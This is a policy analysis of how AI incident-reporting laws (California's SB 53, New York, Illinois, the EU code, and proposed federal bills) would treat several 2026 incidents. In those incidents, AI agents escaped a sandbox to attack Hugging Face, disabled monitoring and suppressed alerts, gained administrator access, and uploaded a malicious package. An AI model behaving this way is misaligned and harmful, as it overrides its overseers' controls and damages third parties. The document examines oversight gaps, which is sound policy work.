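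If that claim is true, it exposes a weakness in the deadlines. California gives a developer 15 days from when it *discovers* an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor its tests closely may never have to report anything. New York's 72 hours can start earlier, once the developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, but that still depends on what the developer has learned. Without a duty to look for incidents, a developer can avoid reporting them by not looking, just as it can avoid publishing test results by not testing if the law doesn't require tests.

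### Which clause failed

The state said the attack didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported in September. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone accesses, alters or copies a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury
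2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

The third clause requires death or bodily injury, but otherwise describes what happened in July. Quiroz-Gutierrez's summary of the law wrongly suggests that damage is enough. The second clause applies only if a single incident causes more than $1 billion in property damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count toward the $1 billion.

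The fourth clause comes closest to covering the attack, because it doesn't require any harm. The models got around OpenAI's controls, and a test of hacking skill isn't obviously a test "designed to elicit" deception. But breaking out of a sandbox through a software flaw may not count as deceiving the developer. The clause also applies only if the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgment first, and if it decides the risk wasn't materially higher, it files nothing for the state to review.

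A later episode at OpenAI fits the clause better. Boone reports that, according to the state, OpenAI disclosed in early October that its internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If the agents did this by deceiving the company during ordinary work, OpenAI may have had to file a report. Outsiders can't find out whether it filed one, because the reports are confidential.

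The injury requirement is hard to reconcile with the law's purpose. In its opening findings, the legislature explains that incident reports should help the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. A model that breaks into another company's servers has shown such a capability whether or not anyone gets hurt. The legislature required bodily injury before the theft of a model's weights triggers a report, but in SB 53's whistleblower protections it used a slightly broader definition that also counts theft that damages property.

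In November, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, by Carnegie's Scott Singer and contributors from several institutions. It judges SB 53 by whether the law produces evidence for later policy. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California still has to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, another at Anthropic, and an adviser at OpenAI, though all three finished their work on it before they moved.

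There is a case for a high reporting threshold. AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September, many of them minor or deliberately provoked, and an office that received reports of them all might overlook the important ones. But a legislature can limit the number of reports without restricting them to incidents that cause injury. It could, for example, require a report whenever a model gets into someone else's computer system.

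### What the other rules would have produced

The New York and Illinois laws weren't in force in July, and they probably wouldn't have covered the attack either, because they use California's definition. If the attack had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by July 24 in New York and Illinois and by August 5 in California, since it knew of the attack by July 21 at the latest. The reports would have gone to New York's financial regulator, California's emergency office, and Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general, but not to the public.

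New York may be able to close the gap without a new statute. Its law lets the new office consider additional reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could ask for reports of intrusions that injure nobody, although a developer might argue in court that this goes beyond the definition legislators chose.

Illinois requires large developers to describe how they identify incidents and manage the risks of internal use. Starting in 2028, outside auditors will check each year whether they comply. If these audits had already been in place, an auditor might have noticed the problem before the attack, because weeks of missed warnings would be a serious finding. However, an audit in January would not have helped in July. Developers also have 30 days after an audit to publish a redacted copy of the report.

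The European code's definition fits the attack best. It includes cyberattacks among the serious breaches that signatories report within five days, even if nobody is injured. OpenAI, which has signed the code, would have had until July 26 to report the attack. It is less clear whether the code covers an experimental model that nobody in Europe could use. The European Commission also couldn't fine anyone under these provisions until August 2.

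California's one other channel was a summary that OpenAI had to send the state if it assessed the catastrophic risk from its internal models after the attack. But the duty covers "any assessment" the developer makes and sets no minimum for how thorough the assessment or the summary should be. Only officials who needed to see the summary would have received it.

### OpenAI asks for a stricter law

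On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to do so. The company wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for potentially serious incidents. It also wanted stronger security throughout development, so that models couldn't get around a company's internal controls.

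Under the monitoring duty, a developer would have to look for escaped agents, so it could no longer avoid the reporting deadline by failing to notice them.

Extending the law to unfinished models would do less by itself. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which might exclude a model partway through training. But the law already provides for reports about internal use, and a model sold to the public could have carried out the same attack without triggering a report if nobody was hurt. OpenAI's definition of a serious incident makes the more important change. It covers conduct that could bypass an outside organization's security and compromise its confidential information. The definition doesn't mention injury and would clearly include the attack on Hugging Face.

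The definition would also leave out much else. Agents could disable OpenAI's own monitoring or take over its servers without necessarily putting any outside organization's data at risk. The definition also would not clearly cover the episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites, which the company did not publicly disclose at first. When OpenAI drafted the definition, it knew far more than legislators did about which kinds of incident it had experienced. This again put OpenAI in the position of the informed principal, and legislators should ask how many of its known incidents the definition would cover and how many it would exclude.

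The request is also only weak evidence that OpenAI has become more cautious. By August, it was already paying for stronger controls, which it said had come at "great cost and delays to frontier research." A law that imposed the same costs on its competitors would reduce its disadvantage, so even a careless company that had just had to buy the controls would want one. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive, on how hard it would be for smaller companies to absorb such costs. The proposal could still be useful, whatever OpenAI's motives for making it.

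Others think California went wrong in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill than SB 53, which he later signed. According to Pho, State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, says Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

### California sues

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September. At the beginning of October, he subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about the security and risks of its models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued on November 16.

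The complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that the company refused to provide details of all the incidents it knew about, and that it answered the subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information," some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. It also alleges other attacks, including on foreign government databases that held health information and on OpenAI itself, where agents gained administrator access to critical systems.

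The state makes these allegations "on information and belief," and no court has ruled on them. Even the figure of 80 is the state's description of what OpenAI told it. The complaint's introduction doesn't define a loss of control, so the total could combine serious attacks with brief escapes that did no damage.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He described "an extensive and transparent effort to understand and address misaligned model activity" since July. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's statement, which lists a detailed technical report, a separate independent report, notices to the affected organizations, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying and disclosing misalignment. OpenAI also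 says there that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. In the quoted statement, the company neither disputes the number of incidents nor explains why the state doesn't have the details.

Both accounts can be largely true. OpenAI may have been unusually open about the attack on Hugging Face while keeping most of the other episodes to itself. That would be selective disclosure, and readers can't judge from detailed reports on one attack how typical it was. An outsider would need at least a list of the 80 episodes, with the date of each, the model involved, the systems it reached and how the company found out.

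The alleged refusal is weaker evidence that the missing incidents are bad than a refusal made before the investigation began would have been. The state knows the records exist, which under the unraveling argument makes silence more damaging. But a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to hand over as little as possible whatever its records contain, because anything it provides could become evidence and even harmless incidents would add to the count.

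The suit could strengthen this motive for every developer. Part of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures, including the October report about disabled monitoring and a research report a month later on how more capable models are harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI would have been safer if it had published less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, and a company that describes its weaknesses accurately is less exposed to that charge. The effect on disclosure will depend partly on whether the courts punish the incidents themselves or the misleading reassurances more heavily.

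The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, a defendant would owe about $200,000, far too little to meet the deterrence condition for a company of this size. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misleading statement or each customer who relied on one.

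The other remedies Bonta seeks matter more. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones, while SB 53's own enforcement clause provides only for fines. SB 53 does make a developer liable for misleading statements about catastrophic risk and for breaking its own framework, so the state could have a claim under it even though the attack didn't count as a reportable incident. But the rule on misleading statements doesn't cover those made reasonably and in good faith, and proving that a statement wasn't would require the kind of internal records the state says it can't get.

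### Anthropic's disclosures

Nine days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began disclosing its own incidents. By September 9 it had described four in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

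Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. If that finding is right, the fourth clause of SB 53 wouldn't apply. The third wouldn't apply either, because the incidents caused no known injuries. Anthropic therefore had no clear duty under SB 53 to report any of the four incidents.

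That conclusion rests on Anthropic's own investigation. A company that found concealment might have had to file a report, which gave it an incentive not to find any, as with capability thresholds. An outside team with access to the transcripts could check the finding.

The timing suggests that one company's bad news can prompt others to disclose their own, as research on earnings disclosures would predict. Constantin reports that Meta also disclosed a breakout within days of OpenAI, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. These disclosures support Pusateri's point that the problem isn't peculiar to OpenAI. It is unclear whether the companies already knew of the incidents in July and were withholding them, or searched their logs only after OpenAI's announcement, which would mean they hadn't been monitoring closely enough. California requires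 only the date of the incident, but a reporting rule should also require the date of discovery.

Anthropic's count of incidents with its models, four in total, is also incomplete, since it leaves out a separate case that British government testers reported. It is not directly comparable with OpenAI's alleged 80, because the four are successful attacks on outsiders and nobody has publicly defined what the 80 are.

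### The case for leaving it to the industry

According to Duball, companies have begun work on adopting a self-regulatory safety framework that President Donald Trump laid out. Defenders of that approach can take some encouragement from the summer of 2026. The public learned about the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI announced it, although SB 53 didn't require a report. OpenAI then published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research investigate. These voluntary disclosures gave outside researchers much more to work with than the short confidential statement that OpenAI would have owed the state if SB 53 had worked as intended.

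Companies can also change their own disclosure rules in weeks. California's first review of some of SB 53's main definitions is due in January 2027, and the law doesn't require officials to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

But OpenAI could not easily have stayed silent about this attack, because Hugging Face had discovered it and could have announced it at any time. Incidents that no outsider has noticed are a better test of self-regulation, and companies' record on those is worse. OpenAI at first kept quiet about its agents' activity on outside websites, and the state alleges that it is still withholding most of its losses of control. Anthropic's disclosures are stronger evidence for the voluntary approach if the victims hadn't already noticed the intrusions.

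Voluntary reports also give officials nothing to enforce. California needed a subpoena to ask for the full set of incidents, and by its own account it still hadn't received the full set by mid-November. Under a law that required a log of every loss of control, the state could have asked for the log in July, and a missing entry would have been a violation.

Mandatory reporting and voluntary publication can support each other. A law could require a brief report on every intrusion into an outside system and leave companies free to publish the technical analysis, which they can write better in their own format than on a regulator's form. A company that had to report an incident anyway would have less reason to hide it from the public and more reason to explain it well.

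### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act deals most directly with the gap in SB 53. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the July version, reports that three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm: loss of control of a model, deception to subvert the developer's controls (except in tests for such deception), and unauthorized access to a model's weights. The bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and have Congress's audit office report every year on whether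 the companies that audit AI developers remain independent of them. Trahan has since revised the bill, so the final wording may differ.

The definitions would treat the incidents of 2026 quite differently:

| Incident | The three state laws | OpenAI's proposed definition | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | Probably not, without an injury | Yes | Yes, as loss of control |
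| OpenAI agents disable monitoring | Possibly, as deception | Not unless outsiders' data is at risk | Probably |
| OpenAI agents gain administrator access to its systems (alleged) | Possibly, if they deceived the company | Not unless outsiders' data is at risk | Probably |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploads a malicious package | Probably not | Only if it could expose confidential data | Probably |

Under the broad trigger, a company would have to report every loss of control, but it could reduce the number it reports by defining the term narrowly. The regulator would need a definition that an engineer can apply to a log file, such as any action a model takes on a system it has no permission to use.

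Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that provided no evidence would presumably get no approval, so it would have good reason to run the tests that a reporting duty alone might discourage. But OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before the company would have needed approval to release them. A rule that takes effect at release would have come too late unless the regulator also asked about incidents during development.

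The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They might learn of an escape from the logs or staff, without waiting for the company to decide whether it qualified as an incident. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would plainly include an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Liability gives a developer a reason to prevent such attacks but also a reason to hide them, so it works much better with evaluators on site. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, the evaluators wouldn't arrive until mid-2028.
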